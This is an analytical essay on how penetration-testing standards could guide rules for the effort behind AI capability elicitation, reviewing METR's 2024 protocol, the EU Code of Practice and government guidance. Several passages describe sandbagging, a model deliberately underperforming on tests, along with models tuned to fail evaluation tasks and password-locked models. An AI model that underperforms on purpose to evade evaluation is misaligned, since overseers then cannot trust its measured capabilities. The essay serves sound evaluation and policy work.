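# Penetration testing standards as templates for specifying AI elicitation effort

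## Penetration tests, capability elicitation and the problem of unstated effort

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, meant to find its weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. Companies hire specialist firms to test their systems, governments test their own networks, and some regulators require testing. Since the 1980s, security professionals, standards bodies and financial supervisors have written documents on what testers may access, who may do the work, how long a test should last and what testers must record afterwards.

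Capability elicitation is younger than penetration testing but has a similar purpose. It uses techniques such as prompting, tools, fine-tuning and more computing time to bring an AI model's measured performance close to what the model can do. Developers and governments need it to find out whether a model could, for example, help somebody break into networks or make a weapon. Guidelines for this work mostly ask for "state-of-the-art" or "adequate" effort without defining those terms. Security testing faced the same problem much earlier, and its documents record several attempts to specify effort more exactly, with uneven results.

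### Scans, penetration tests and red teams

Clients often buy one kind of security test under the name of another, so the differences between similar terms matter. A vulnerability scan is a largely automatic check that identifies the operating systems and main programs on each machine, compares them with a database of known flaws and lists the matches. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for federal agencies, describes scanning as fast and easy but warns of many false alarms. It also notes that weaknesses rarely exist in isolation, and that several low-risk ones can add up to a serious one.

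A penetration tester looks for those combinations. Suppose a scan lists an outdated print server and a shared folder with loose permissions, both low-risk. The tester breaks into the print server, reaches the folder from there, finds a password in it and logs in to the payroll system. Scarfone and colleagues divide the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The parties agree on rules and goals during planning, and management gives its approval. The testers map the system and list likely weaknesses during discovery, then try to exploit them in the attack phase. After a partial success they return to discovery, because access to one machine reveals others.

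Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, describes penetration testing as a mock enemy attack by a friendly team and explains why it is hard to specify. Ordinary testing checks whether a product meets its specification. Nobody writes a specification for flaws, so penetration testers have to invent their own test cases. The list of possible tests therefore has no natural end, and somebody has to decide when to stop.

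A red team imitates a particular adversary, usually over weeks and without the defenders' knowledge. The US Defense Department's definition, which ExecutiveGov quotes, is a group with authority to emulate a potential adversary's attack capabilities. Senior managers know about the exercise and the IT staff do not, which makes it a good test of whether anyone notices an intruder. It is a poor way to find every weakness. Scarfone and colleagues, who call this covert testing, say that the testers normally use the most rudimentary flaws to get in and leave many others undiscovered. (AI companies use "red teaming" more loosely, for almost any adversarial prompting of a model.)

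### What a model can do, and what a test shows

Suppose a tester asks a model, in a single message, for an input that will crash a small program with a hidden bug. The model returns a plausible guess that fails, and the tester records that the model cannot do the task. A second tester lets the same model run the program, read the error messages and try repeatedly. One of these attempts crashes the program, which shows that the first tester's record was wrong.

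Repetition alone makes a large difference. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, twenty independent attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). The evaluation organisation METR reported in a 2024 example protocol for testing autonomous capabilities that success can vary widely between runs, even with an identical prompt and random sampling switched off.

Under-elicitation means testing a model with too little effort or skill, and so underestimating its ability. METR warned that evaluators can easily get a misleading result unless they work deliberately at elicitation, and that even after some effort it remains unclear whether other circumstances would bring out much stronger capabilities. Sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, looks the same in the scores, but its cause lies in the model, so more hours of the same testing may not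 fix it.

### "We found nothing"

A successful break-in shows that a system is vulnerable, however little work it took, but a failed one shows only that this particular attempt did not succeed. Two penetration test reports might both end with "no critical vulnerabilities found", one after a junior employee ran a scanner from outside the network for two days, the other after five specialists with the source code worked for six weeks. Unless the reports state who did the testing, how, with what access and for how long, readers cannot tell them apart and learn little from either. Readers likewise learn little from the statement that a model "could not complete the task" without the same details about how evaluators tried to elicit the capability.

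Practitioners have complained about this for years. In interviews for Infosec Institute's *Standards for Penetration Testing*, Christopher Nickerson of the testing firm Lares Consulting said he had seen hundreds of supposed penetration test reports that amounted to a scan. Rob Havelt, then head of penetration testing at Trustwave's SpiderLabs, described firms that ran bulk scanners and some automatic attack tools for a few days and charged thousands of dollars. Pete Herzog, who runs a rival standards project, compared security testing to dentistry as a "blind-trust service" in which the client cannot see what the expert sees and has to take the expert's word. More than a decade later, *Apples, Pears, and Oranges* (Bos, 2025) described clients who receive wildly different quotes for what they take to be the same test.

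Nickerson, Havelt and Bos all worked for firms that sell more expensive tests, so they had good reason to resent cheap competitors. But those competitors could succeed only because the term "penetration test" did not specify how much work was involved.

Scarfone and colleagues observe that testing often has a narrow scope because resources, especially time, are limited, while malicious attackers can take as long as they need. This limit applies even to an honest and skilled team, which gives a second reason to report the effort behind a null result. Readers need to compare that effort with what a real attacker could put in.

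### Who writes the standards, and whom they bind

Practitioners wrote two of the documents, which are binding only if a contract names them. *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard*, or PTES, has seven sections, which cover a test from the first conversation with the client to the final report. The Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual (OSSTMM) comes from ISECOM, a non-profit institute in Catalonia under Herzog's direction. It covers human, physical, wireless, telecommunications and data-network security, and its current edition, version 3, dates from 2010. *The Vacuity of the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual* (2020), a critical study, identifies the manual's security metrics and analysis of trust as the features that distinguish it from other methodologies.

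The Orange Book, officially the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, was a US Defense Department scheme for grading how well a computer system could protect sensitive information. It appeared in 1983 and became a department standard in December 1985. A vendor who wanted one of the top three grades (B2, B3 or A1) had to submit the product to penetration testing. According to Weissman, the product passed if the testers finished without discovering a security flaw. The result therefore depended heavily on how hard the testers searched, and the Orange Book specified how many testers there should be and how many hours they should work.

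Canada and several European countries wrote their own criteria. In the 1990s, these governments and the United States merged their schemes into the Common Criteria, now the international standard ISO/IEC 15408. Approved laboratories evaluate a product and a national body certifies it. Certification is voluntary unless a government buyer or a law requires it. The scheme's best-known feature is attack potential, a point score for what an attacker needs to carry out an attack.

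European finance has the strongest obligation to run penetration tests. DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires significant institutions (in practice the large banks under the European Central Bank's direct supervision) to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). A threat-led penetration test is a supervised red-team test of a financial firm's live systems, based on intelligence about real attackers. TIBER-EU, the central banks' framework for running these tests, is on its own only guidance that authorities are "encouraged" to adopt, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Eurosystem updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA* (2025). Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025) reports that the ECB has since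 adopted it for the tests that DORA makes compulsory.

Governments also write rules of engagement, which set out how a test may proceed, its limits, its contacts and the conditions for stopping it. NIST's glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* adds that the rules authorise the team to carry out defined activities without asking for further permission. Scarfone and colleagues' guide includes a template, which is optional for private organisations. Within the US military, a binding Defense Department (DoD) instruction of January 2024 sets the scope and authority of cyber red teams and the process for validating their skills. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a comparable scheme for civilian bodies, which its *CHECK penetration testing* describes as setting standards that government departments, the public sector and operators of critical infrastructure can trust.

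### PTES and its missing levels

Of all these documents, PTES was the most direct response to unstated effort. PTES's *FAQ* traces the standard to a discussion in early 2009 about whether penetration testing had any value. Nickerson told Infosec Institute that it began slightly later, in November 2010, when a client's previous "penetration test" turned out to be just another scan and he wrote to colleagues asking them to put an end to the problem. About twenty of them met at the ShmooCon hacker conference, and *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) Alpha Released* (Kennedy, 2011) announced the first public draft in March 2011.

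According to its FAQ, PTES is a baseline written by practitioners that defines the minimum work a basic penetration test requires, so that clients can demand a specific amount of work. Several "levels" above the baseline were planned for organisations with higher security needs. The copy of the standard on the documentation site Read the Docs, labelled an unofficial fork, gives its version as 1.0 and defers the levels to version 2.0. Version 2.0 would set intensity levels for each element of a test, so that a client could state how sophisticated an adversary it expected and the tester could work harder where it mattered.

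Version 2.0 does not seem to have come out. In September 2026 the fork still described it as coming soon. Bos, recommending PTES to clients in 2025, describes the familiar seven phases and mentions no second version. Fluid Attacks' *PTES*, an entry in the security firm's database of standards, relies on version 1.1 from 2014.

Only one section of the standard, PTES's *Intelligence Gathering*, shows what the levels might have looked like. It covers the research that testers do before they attack, and it defines three levels. Level 1 is a mostly click-button exercise for a company that needs to satisfy a compliance rule, which the section calls the bare minimum for saying that the work took place. Level 2 adds some manual analysis and a good understanding of the business. Level 3, with an army red team as the example, requires deep manual analysis and "most likely a large number of hours".

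This helps a client and tester agree on which kind of job they mean, but it would not settle a dispute. A client who paid for level 3 and suspects it received level 2 has no number to check the work against, because the standard does not define how many hours count as large.

### Requirements that an auditor can check

An auditable requirement is one on which two competent auditors with the same records would reach the same verdict. Compare two clauses from a possible rule on AI testing:

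- The evaluator shall use state-of-the-art elicitation.
- The evaluator shall give the model, for each task, a computing budget of at least twice what human labour on that task would cost.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses wording like the first clause. One auditor may think that careful prompting meets it while another expects weeks of fine-tuning, and they could not settle the disagreement by checking the logs. The second clause follows METR's 2024 protocol. If the task documentation gives eight hours of work at $100 an hour, the labour costs $800 and the budget must be at least $1,600. Two auditors who can read the documentation and the run settings will agree on whether the budget meets that requirement.

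They will agree only on something fairly narrow. An evaluator could meet the clause with a clumsy prompt and broken tools, or with a model that stops after spending $40 of its $1,600. METR evidently saw this, because its protocol also judges whether elicitation was adequate by asking whether a different team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance. That is much closer to what a reader of the results wants to know, but honest experts can disagree about the answer. A rule could make it easier to check by having a second team try for a fixed number of days and by setting in advance how large an improvement would count as a failure.

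Some security testers distrust exact requirements. Havelt supported PTES but told Infosec Institute that he would campaign against it if it ever became a checklist. Herzog explained that OSSTMM specifies what, when and where to test but not how, partly because testers wanted room to be creative. He also feared that newcomers would do only what the list required, and that a tester who completed every item without breaking in would declare the system secure.

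These are good objections to prescribing techniques. They have less force against requiring a minimum number of attempts or hours, or requiring testers to keep records, because these requirements leave the tester free to choose the method. But Herzog's worry that the minimum becomes the whole job still applies, and the problem may be worse in AI testing, since a developer that wants to release a model has little reason to keep testing after meeting the minimum.

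## What AI elicitation guidelines require today

Few AI elicitation guidelines set a minimum level of effort at which a developer could stop. Some requirements are countable, such as "run each task ten times", and auditors can check these as written. Others are relative to something outside the test, such as "match the techniques that likely attackers use". To check one of these, two auditors must first agree on what to compare the test with and how to measure the difference. Still others are open to judgement, such as "provide adequate computing power", and for these the auditors must agree on how much is enough.

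The countable requirements in the main published texts mostly concern records and data handling. The texts nearly always define how hard evaluators must try in relative terms or leave it open.

### METR's guidelines of 2024

METR (2024) published the most detailed early guidelines for capability elicitation alongside its example protocol. The guidelines aimed to estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without requiring the evaluator to make all of those improvements first. METR gave several reasons for not simply testing the model as it stands. Someone might steal the model and fine-tune it, and after a wide release, many users will try many different prompts. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the test's specific tasks while leaving most of the underlying ability intact.

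The evaluator divides the tasks into a development set, for practice, and a test set, for the final score. The work begins with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, letting it reason step by step, and giving it a command line and some way to keep track of long tasks. The evaluator then runs the model on the development set and studies why it fails. METR sorted the failures by how easily more work would remove them:

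- "Spurious" failures have an easy fix that works everywhere. Examples are a refusal on ethical grounds, which a little fine-tuning would remove, and a bug that cuts off the task instructions. The evaluator must correct all of these, even those that first appear in the final test, and may do so by counting the run as a success.
- "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. The evaluator must try to remove them on the development set, but any that remain in the final test count as failures.
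- "Tradeoffs" have a fix that would help on one task and hurt on others. A model might check each step so carefully that it runs out of its computing budget. The evaluator can either treat these as spurious or work on them in the development set and accept what remains.

This sorting can greatly change a result. Suppose a model solves 8 of 20 test tasks, refuses 5, crashes on 1 because of a bug and misunderstands the other 6. If the evaluator counts the refusals and the crash as successes, the score rises from 8 to 14.

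Work on the development set ends when the evaluator has fixed the spurious failures and dealt with every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, the evaluator can stop after dealing with the five most important causes. The number is fixed, but evaluators decide for themselves what counts as one cause. "Uses the web browser badly" could be one cause or four, so two teams could follow the rule and stop at very different points.

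METR also described how a third party could check the work. The reviewer reads the transcripts of the test runs and confirms that every failed run has a written explanation and that the failure is of a type the evaluator may leave unfixed. The reviewer still has to judge whether a failure was spurious. METR listed signs of a spurious failure of behaviour, including that an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, and that the same mistake tends to recur in the same direction.

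METR also suggested testing the evaluators themselves with a "password-locked" model, which is trained to perform poorly unless the prompt contains a password. The evaluators run their whole procedure on it, and if the procedure works, the lock should make no difference to the final score. This is one of the few checks in current guidelines that test the evaluators' skill rather than their paperwork, but METR did not make it mandatory.

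At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough to allow for later improvement. If further work on similar models had typically raised scores from 30% to 40%, an evaluator who measured 30% would plan for a model that scores 40%. METR had studied how much such work helped, but described its estimates as very approximate and thought that others could probably improve agents much more, especially with access to the model's weights. Evaluators do not have to rule out that another team would find a large improvement within a week by trying 100 strategies.

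METR labelled these materials version 0.1 and hoped that a small, experienced team could complete the elicitation within a month. It had not yet run a full evaluation with this method and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

METR has since taken up other questions, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers how well one model can monitor another and how much AI speeds up software developers. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It still lists METR's 2024 protocol as further reading on testing AI agents, which are systems that use tools to work through a task in many steps.

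### Appendix 3 of the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has more legal weight than any other text on elicitation. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The rules for testing are in Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter (reproduced online in Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). They cover models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones, and apply to the full assessment that a developer must complete before release, but not to lighter tests during development.

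Signatories must use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", with techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and sandbagging. The appendix gives examples, including more computing time, better tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering, but does not specify how much of each is enough. The chapter's glossary gives only a rough definition, placing the state of the art somewhere beyond best practice, so a developer cannot comply just by following accepted industry practice. An auditor would need to know the most advanced techniques, some of which developers may keep secret.

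Appendix 3 adds two minimum conditions, both relative. One is that evaluators must test the model the way its users will probably use it, for example by giving it equivalent tools. This is fairly easy to check when a product exists or is in preparation. If a company plans to sell a coding assistant with a command line and a web browser, the auditor can check whether the tested model had both.

The evaluators must also match the elicitation capabilities of the relevant misuse actors, the people or groups who might use the model to cause harm. A student working alone and a state intelligence agency would require very different tests. The requirement depends on the developer's own risk scenarios, so it can be checked only if those scenarios describe the actor's skills, money and computing power in some detail.

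There are only three figures in Appendix 3 that an auditor could count against, and none of them is binding:

- Three years of work in a relevant field is one of several "indicative" qualifications for evaluators. A PhD is another, and so is having developed a published evaluation method. The binding duty is that the team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk.
- Twenty business days is an example of a suitable period for designing, running and analysing an evaluation. The binding duty is to allow appropriate time.
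- Twenty business days is also an example of how long a public call for external evaluators might stay open. The binding duty is to begin the search early.

The Code describes at least 20 days of testing as suitable for most risks and methods. A developer that tested for eight days would not automatically have broken the Code, but it would have to explain why eight were appropriate. Even 20 days might not be enough for an unusual risk or a new method.

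The Safety & Security Chapter does set binding numbers outside Appendix 3. Signatories must confirm their safety framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The softer wording in Appendix 3 therefore looks deliberate.

Appendix 3 gives no figure for computing power, even as an example. Computing budgets must be "adequate", including for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and so must staffing and engineering support. An auditor could confirm that the evaluators repeated some runs but, without a required number, could not show that they repeated too few.

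The clause on external evaluators is easier to audit. Signatories must have independent outsiders test the model as well as testing it themselves, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. The second is for a developer that searched early but found no qualified evaluator. That developer must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. An auditor could check most of this from contracts, test reports and the dates of a public call for evaluators. But the outsiders must also follow Appendix 3, so they face the same question of what state-of-the-art elicitation means.

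### Enforcement without a revised text

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about the part of the Act that covers those models.

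The Code itself does not appear to have changed. Its chairs had recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years. In October 2026, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, still referred to a revised Code as something the AI Office might produce.

The Commission has clarified some of the open wording through separate publications. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in late October, includes a detailed checklist for deciding who in a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published a week earlier, reports on a workshop where the AI Office discussed a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The *Call for participants* of 27 November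 announced another workshop, to be held in January 2027, on evaluators who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, including how long they should stay.

These publications show that the Commission is willing to turn open wording into specific criteria. They mainly concern who does the work and what access they have, and leave the clause on state-of-the-art elicitation unchanged. GovAI found that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and that their results are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

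Martino Lena objects that developers also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose that these are decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without telling developers how to choose. An auditor would then have much better records, but could not tell from them whether a disclosed choice, such as stopping after ten attempts, was good enough.

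### Guidance from government institutes and industry

The July 2026 recommendations on elicitation from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are more exact than the Code, though they have no legal force. The network, whose ten members include the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, wrote them for third-party evaluators. They begin by recommending that evaluators divide the test questions, using two to five for first experiments, 70–80% for improving prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. With 200 questions, that might mean 4 for experiments, 150 for improvements and 46 for the score.

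The division matters because an evaluator who adjusts a prompt until it works on particular questions will get an inflated score on them. The network calls reusing the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. An auditor can easily check for overlap by comparing the lists of questions. The percentages are only a rule of thumb. With a very large set of questions, evaluators would not need to use 70% of them for improvements.

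Evaluators should also record each change they made, why they made it and what effect it had. They should keep full logs, note the model version and settings, and label each run as a debugging, development or final run. An auditor could reconstruct much of the elicitation work from these records. The document is less specific about how much work evaluators should do. It advises them to run several trials per question, without giving a number, and to balance the number of trials against their budget.

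The document also leaves out many of the tests that matter most for misuse, including red teaming, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps people compared with, for example, an internet search. It covers existing tests that are graded automatically.

Britain's AI Security Institute gives researchers a checklist in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. They should set a baseline, run a pilot study, correct egregious failures and exhaust the prompting techniques that could help. The last step has no clear end, since someone can always write another prompt. The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats its more intuitive parts as evolving norms. It also cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. If much of that gain comes from craft, a checklist that covers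 only the science could miss a large difference between a good team and a poor one.

The AI Security Institute is stricter about whether a test works at all. Its *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires evaluation developers to supply a log file proving that a leading model or a human can complete at least one sample task. If the evaluation has distinct categories, they should supply one for each. This catches tests that nobody could pass, perhaps because a necessary file is missing. Two auditors would easily agree on whether the log exists and shows a success.

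In the United States, the main body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In January 2026 it released AI 800-2, a first draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March, and the international network was still citing this first draft in July. A companion document, AI 800-3, covers statistics. It uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show how a different statistical method can often measure the uncertainty in scores more precisely. That helps readers interpret a score, but no statistical method can correct for poor elicitation. If weak prompts hold a model at 20% when it could reach 60%, a better method will only estimate the 20% more precisely.

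Industry guidance leaves more to the developer. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, describes how members use outside assessments "where appropriate" and in a "fit-for-purpose" form. An auditor could find out whether an assessment took place, but couldn't conclude from the report that one should have. A month later, in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum asked NIST to write separate testing guidance for advanced general-purpose models.

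Independent evaluators have gone further on access and disclosure. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows AEF-1, a standard it helped write with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety fine-tuning, and it discloses which configurations it had for each evaluation. An auditor can check the disclosure against the test logs.

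### The case for flexible wording

The main argument for open wording is that elicitation methods change faster than rules do. In 2024, for example, METR's guidelines suggested GPT-4 as a reference model and a minimum setup of step-by-step reasoning, a command line and a way to manage long tasks. If a regulator had copied that list into a binding rule, a developer could have satisfied it in 2026 with a weaker setup than many paying customers use. A rule requiring "state of the art" elicitation would have become stricter each year without being amended.

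The Code relies on this reasoning. The recitals (introductory statements of principle) of its Safety & Security Chapter refer to the rapid pace of AI development and call for interpreting the rules according to their purpose. They also state that a developer may find a more efficient method that works equally well or better.

Open-ended wording also makes it harder to comply in form only. If a rule requires "state-of-the-art elicitation", a regulator can object to careless prompting even if it lasted 20 days.

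Tests also differ too much for one set of numbers to suit them all. A multiple-choice test of chemistry knowledge might take an afternoon, while a test of whether an agent can break into a company network might take weeks. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that a NIST draft of August 2026 helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all" tests. The AI Security Institute reports that one question from a discussion between evaluators was how flexible report templates should be, given the wide range of evaluations they might have to cover.

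The small number of developers strengthens the case in Europe. The Code's chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the rules for systemic risk. A regulator can discuss each evaluation in detail with that many companies, but it needs staff who know current methods about as well as the developers do. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and Mätzler reports that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

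Elicitation techniques change quickly, and security testers dislike checklists. Both are reasons not to fix techniques in a rule. Requirements to log every run, set a stopping point in advance or have a second team try to beat the result would not become outdated in the same way, and the second team would bring newer methods as they appear.

Numbers that go out of date, such as computing budgets, could be put in separate guidance. The recitals already provide for reading the chapter together with any guidance from the AI Office. The Office could therefore publish a minimum budget for a particular kind of test and revise it every six months. The Code would keep its open wording to guard against careless work that meets the minimum.

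### What an auditor could check

| Text | Requirement | Kind | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2024 | Explain every failed test run in writing | Countable | Whether each failed transcript has an explanation |
| METR, 2024 | Deal with the five most important causes of failure if new ones keep appearing | Countable, but evaluators define a "cause" | The list of causes and the attempted fixes |
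| METR, 2024 | Know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically | Relative to other teams | How much a second team improves the result; METR set no limit |
| Safety & Security Chapter, Appendix 3.2 | Use at least state-of-the-art elicitation | Open | Which techniques the team used, but not whether they were enough |
| Safety & Security Chapter, Appendix 3.2 | Match relevant misuse actors | Relative | The test set-up against the developer's description of the actor, if it is detailed enough |
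| Safety & Security Chapter, Appendix 3.4 | Allow appropriate time, for example at least 20 business days | Open, with an illustrative number | Start and end dates, and the reasons for any shorter period |
| Safety & Security Chapter, Appendix 3.4 | Provide adequate computing budgets | Open | The amount spent and the number of repeated runs, with no figure to compare them with |
| Safety & Security Chapter, Appendix 3.5 | Use independent external evaluators, with two exceptions | Mostly countable | Contracts and reports, or evidence for an exception |
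| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026 | Keep the final test questions separate from those used for improvement | Countable; the percentages are a rule of thumb | Lists of questions and the labels on each run |
| AI Security Institute, evaluation standard | Prove that a model or human can complete at least one sample | Countable | The log file |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2025 | Use third-party assessments where appropriate | Open | Whether one took place, but not whether one should have |

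## Scope, access and rules of engagement

To judge how hard evaluators tried, auditors need to know what the evaluators were testing and what they had permission to do to it. Security testers settle both in writing before they start, because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries.

PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions* separates scope (what the testers will test) from rules of engagement (how they will test it). It recommends a separate meeting for each, because people who discuss targets, methods and prices together tend to muddle them.

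### From questionnaire to signature

A PTES test begins with a questionnaire. For a network test, the client states how many IP addresses the testers will attack, whether a firewall might affect the results and at what hours the attacks may run. The client also decides whether testers who break into a machine should look for more weaknesses on it, try to take full control of it or attack the passwords stored there, and whether any password attack should be minimal, dictionary-based or exhaustive. The client's system administrators answer other questions, such as which machines tend to crash, which belong to somebody else and when anyone last restored a backup.

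The number of targets does not determine how much work the testers will do. PTES gives the example of a client that offers $100,000 for a test of 100 addresses, or $1,000 each. At that rate, a firm would earn $1,000 for testing one business-critical application, which takes far more work than one address in a large batch. PTES warns that a firm that undercharges has a motive to do an incomplete job. An AI rule that specified only the number of test tasks would also leave open how much work the testers must do on each one.

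The client then supplies a list of addresses or domain names, and the testers check that the client owns them, since an error could lead them to attack someone else's systems, such as a hospital's. The client cannot give permission on behalf of its suppliers, so testers need separate consent from any cloud provider or web host whose systems the test will involve. Laws differ between countries, and PTES makes each tester responsible for checking the law wherever the servers are.

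Start and end dates mainly protect the testing firm from requests for unpaid extra work. They also give a later reader a fixed period to check against the logs.

The rules of engagement cover conduct during the test. The parties agree on the time of day for testing, hold short daily meetings and approve in writing any false story that testers will use to deceive staff. They also decide whether the client's defenders may block the testers' addresses. Blocking makes sense if the test includes the defenders' response, but it mostly wastes time when both sides are working together through a long list of machines.

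PTES has strict rules for handling evidence. Testers often need to prove that they could reach sensitive data without taking it. A screenshot of a database's structure and file permissions can be enough. Testers encrypt the evidence they keep and clean their machines between jobs. If they find illegal material, they notify the police before the client and take no instructions from the client about it.

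An emergency contact list names every tester, their manager, two technical contacts at the client and at each target organisation, and one senior manager at the client. Each person should be reachable in two ways at any hour. Before testing may begin, the client must sign a permission document that states the scope, acknowledges that testing can make systems unstable and releases the testers from liability for crashes.

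### What governments require

The rules-of-engagement template by Scarfone and colleagues covers similar topics but gives more attention to prohibitions and interruptions. It includes an "exclude list" of systems that testers may not touch, such as a payroll database that the organisation cannot risk losing. The plan should also state unambiguously which activities are forbidden, such as creating or changing files. At a minimum, the test team leader and the organisation's senior management sign the plan. Testers need specific permission, normally in writing, from a signatory or the person in charge to depart from the rules later.

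The template also requires criteria for halting the test and a process for resuming it. If the testers cause an incident or discover a real intruder, Scarfone and colleagues recommend stopping until the organisation has dealt with it and approved a restart. Often, only work on the affected systems has to stop. The guide is old but still in use. GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, a contract template from the US government's purchasing agency, lists it among its references.

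Military red teams need several layers of approval. Under the Department of Defense's instruction (DoD, 2024), the National Security Agency certifies each team, US Cyber Command accredits it to work across military networks, and an official responsible for the network authorises each event. The instruction overrides any conflicting guidance in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2013 manual on certifying red teams. It leaves detailed conduct to Cyber Command's standing ground rules and each mission's rules of engagement, and contains no general list of forbidden techniques or conditions for halting an event.

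When a red team attacks a live network to assess its defences, only "trusted agents" inside the target organisation know what the team is doing. These agents help to distinguish the test from a real attack. They sign non-disclosure agreements and may not reveal when an operation begins or ends, or which addresses the team is using. Afterwards, the organisation must reset its network and destroy any notes that list the team's addresses and technical signatures. Defenders who kept those notes could do well in the next test just by recognising the testers.

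FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying cloud services, went further in prescribing the content of a test. The guidance that FedRAMP (2022) issued as version 3 made six attack routes mandatory:

- from outside to the provider's own staff, by sending deceptive emails to its administrators
- from the internet to the cloud service
- from a customer's account to the provider's management systems
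- from one customer's account to another's
- from a mobile app to the service
- from software installed on customers' machines to the service

A provider with no mobile app could mark the mobile route as out of scope, but any other departure from the list of attack routes needed approval from the authorising official, who represents the government. This official also had to approve the rules of engagement before testing began. Providers had an incentive to allow every route on the list, because the assessor could record an untested route as a high-risk finding.

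FedRAMP required specific access for several attack routes. For the attack from one customer to another, the provider had to supply two full customer accounts. For attacks on the provider's management systems, testers used the highest permissions any customer could have. The provider also had to let the testers past its firewalls and deliver their deceptive emails unflagged. FedRAMP explained that the email exercise was meant to test the staff, not the email filter. A good filter would have blocked the emails, and the test would not have shown whether administrators would type their passwords into a fake page.

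FedRAMP is now abandoning much of this approach. FedRAMP (2026) keeps its legacy documents only for reference during the transition to a new set of rules. These are expected to cover existing certifications fully from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The rules on finding weaknesses, in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. They require providers to use "appropriate techniques", give penetration testing as one example among several and list no attack routes. They also advise providers not to weaken their security to make an assessment easier, which is hard to reconcile with the old instruction to let testers past the firewall.

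FedRAMP says it is removing nearly all the requirements it added to the government's standard security controls because most of them did not improve security. Some mandatory routes for AI tests will probably prove useless too. But auditors could check a test report against each of the six routes, while they have no similar way to check whether a technique was "appropriate".

### A frozen target and a stated attacker

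AI tests also need one of the conditions Weissman set in his guideline for the Naval Research Laboratory. The vendor must supply a frozen copy of the system, identical to the product in its records, and must not fix flaws in that copy during the test. If the vendor fixes a flaw partway through, the earlier results describe a different version of the system from the one still being tested.

Scarfone and colleagues report that administrators may want to fix each weakness immediately and have the testers recheck it. Others tighten their settings before a test and loosen them afterwards, so the testers examine a safer system than the one in everyday use.

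Weissman also wanted the copy to stand alone, away from real users, because successful attacks can crash a system or destroy files. He describes a test at a sensitive agency in the early 1980s in which the team found flaws within an hour and planted code to bypass the access controls. The code was off by a few bytes and started an endless printing loop that blocked the team's terminal, so the testers had to interrupt the test and repair their patch from another terminal.

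FedRAMP's 2022 guidance, by contrast, required tests of the management system to use the live production environment, because development copies are rarely identical to it. Model weights (the numbers that training produces) largely avoid this problem, since a copied file is the same as the original. The filters, instructions and monitoring around a model are harder to reproduce, so evaluators have good reason to test those on the live service.

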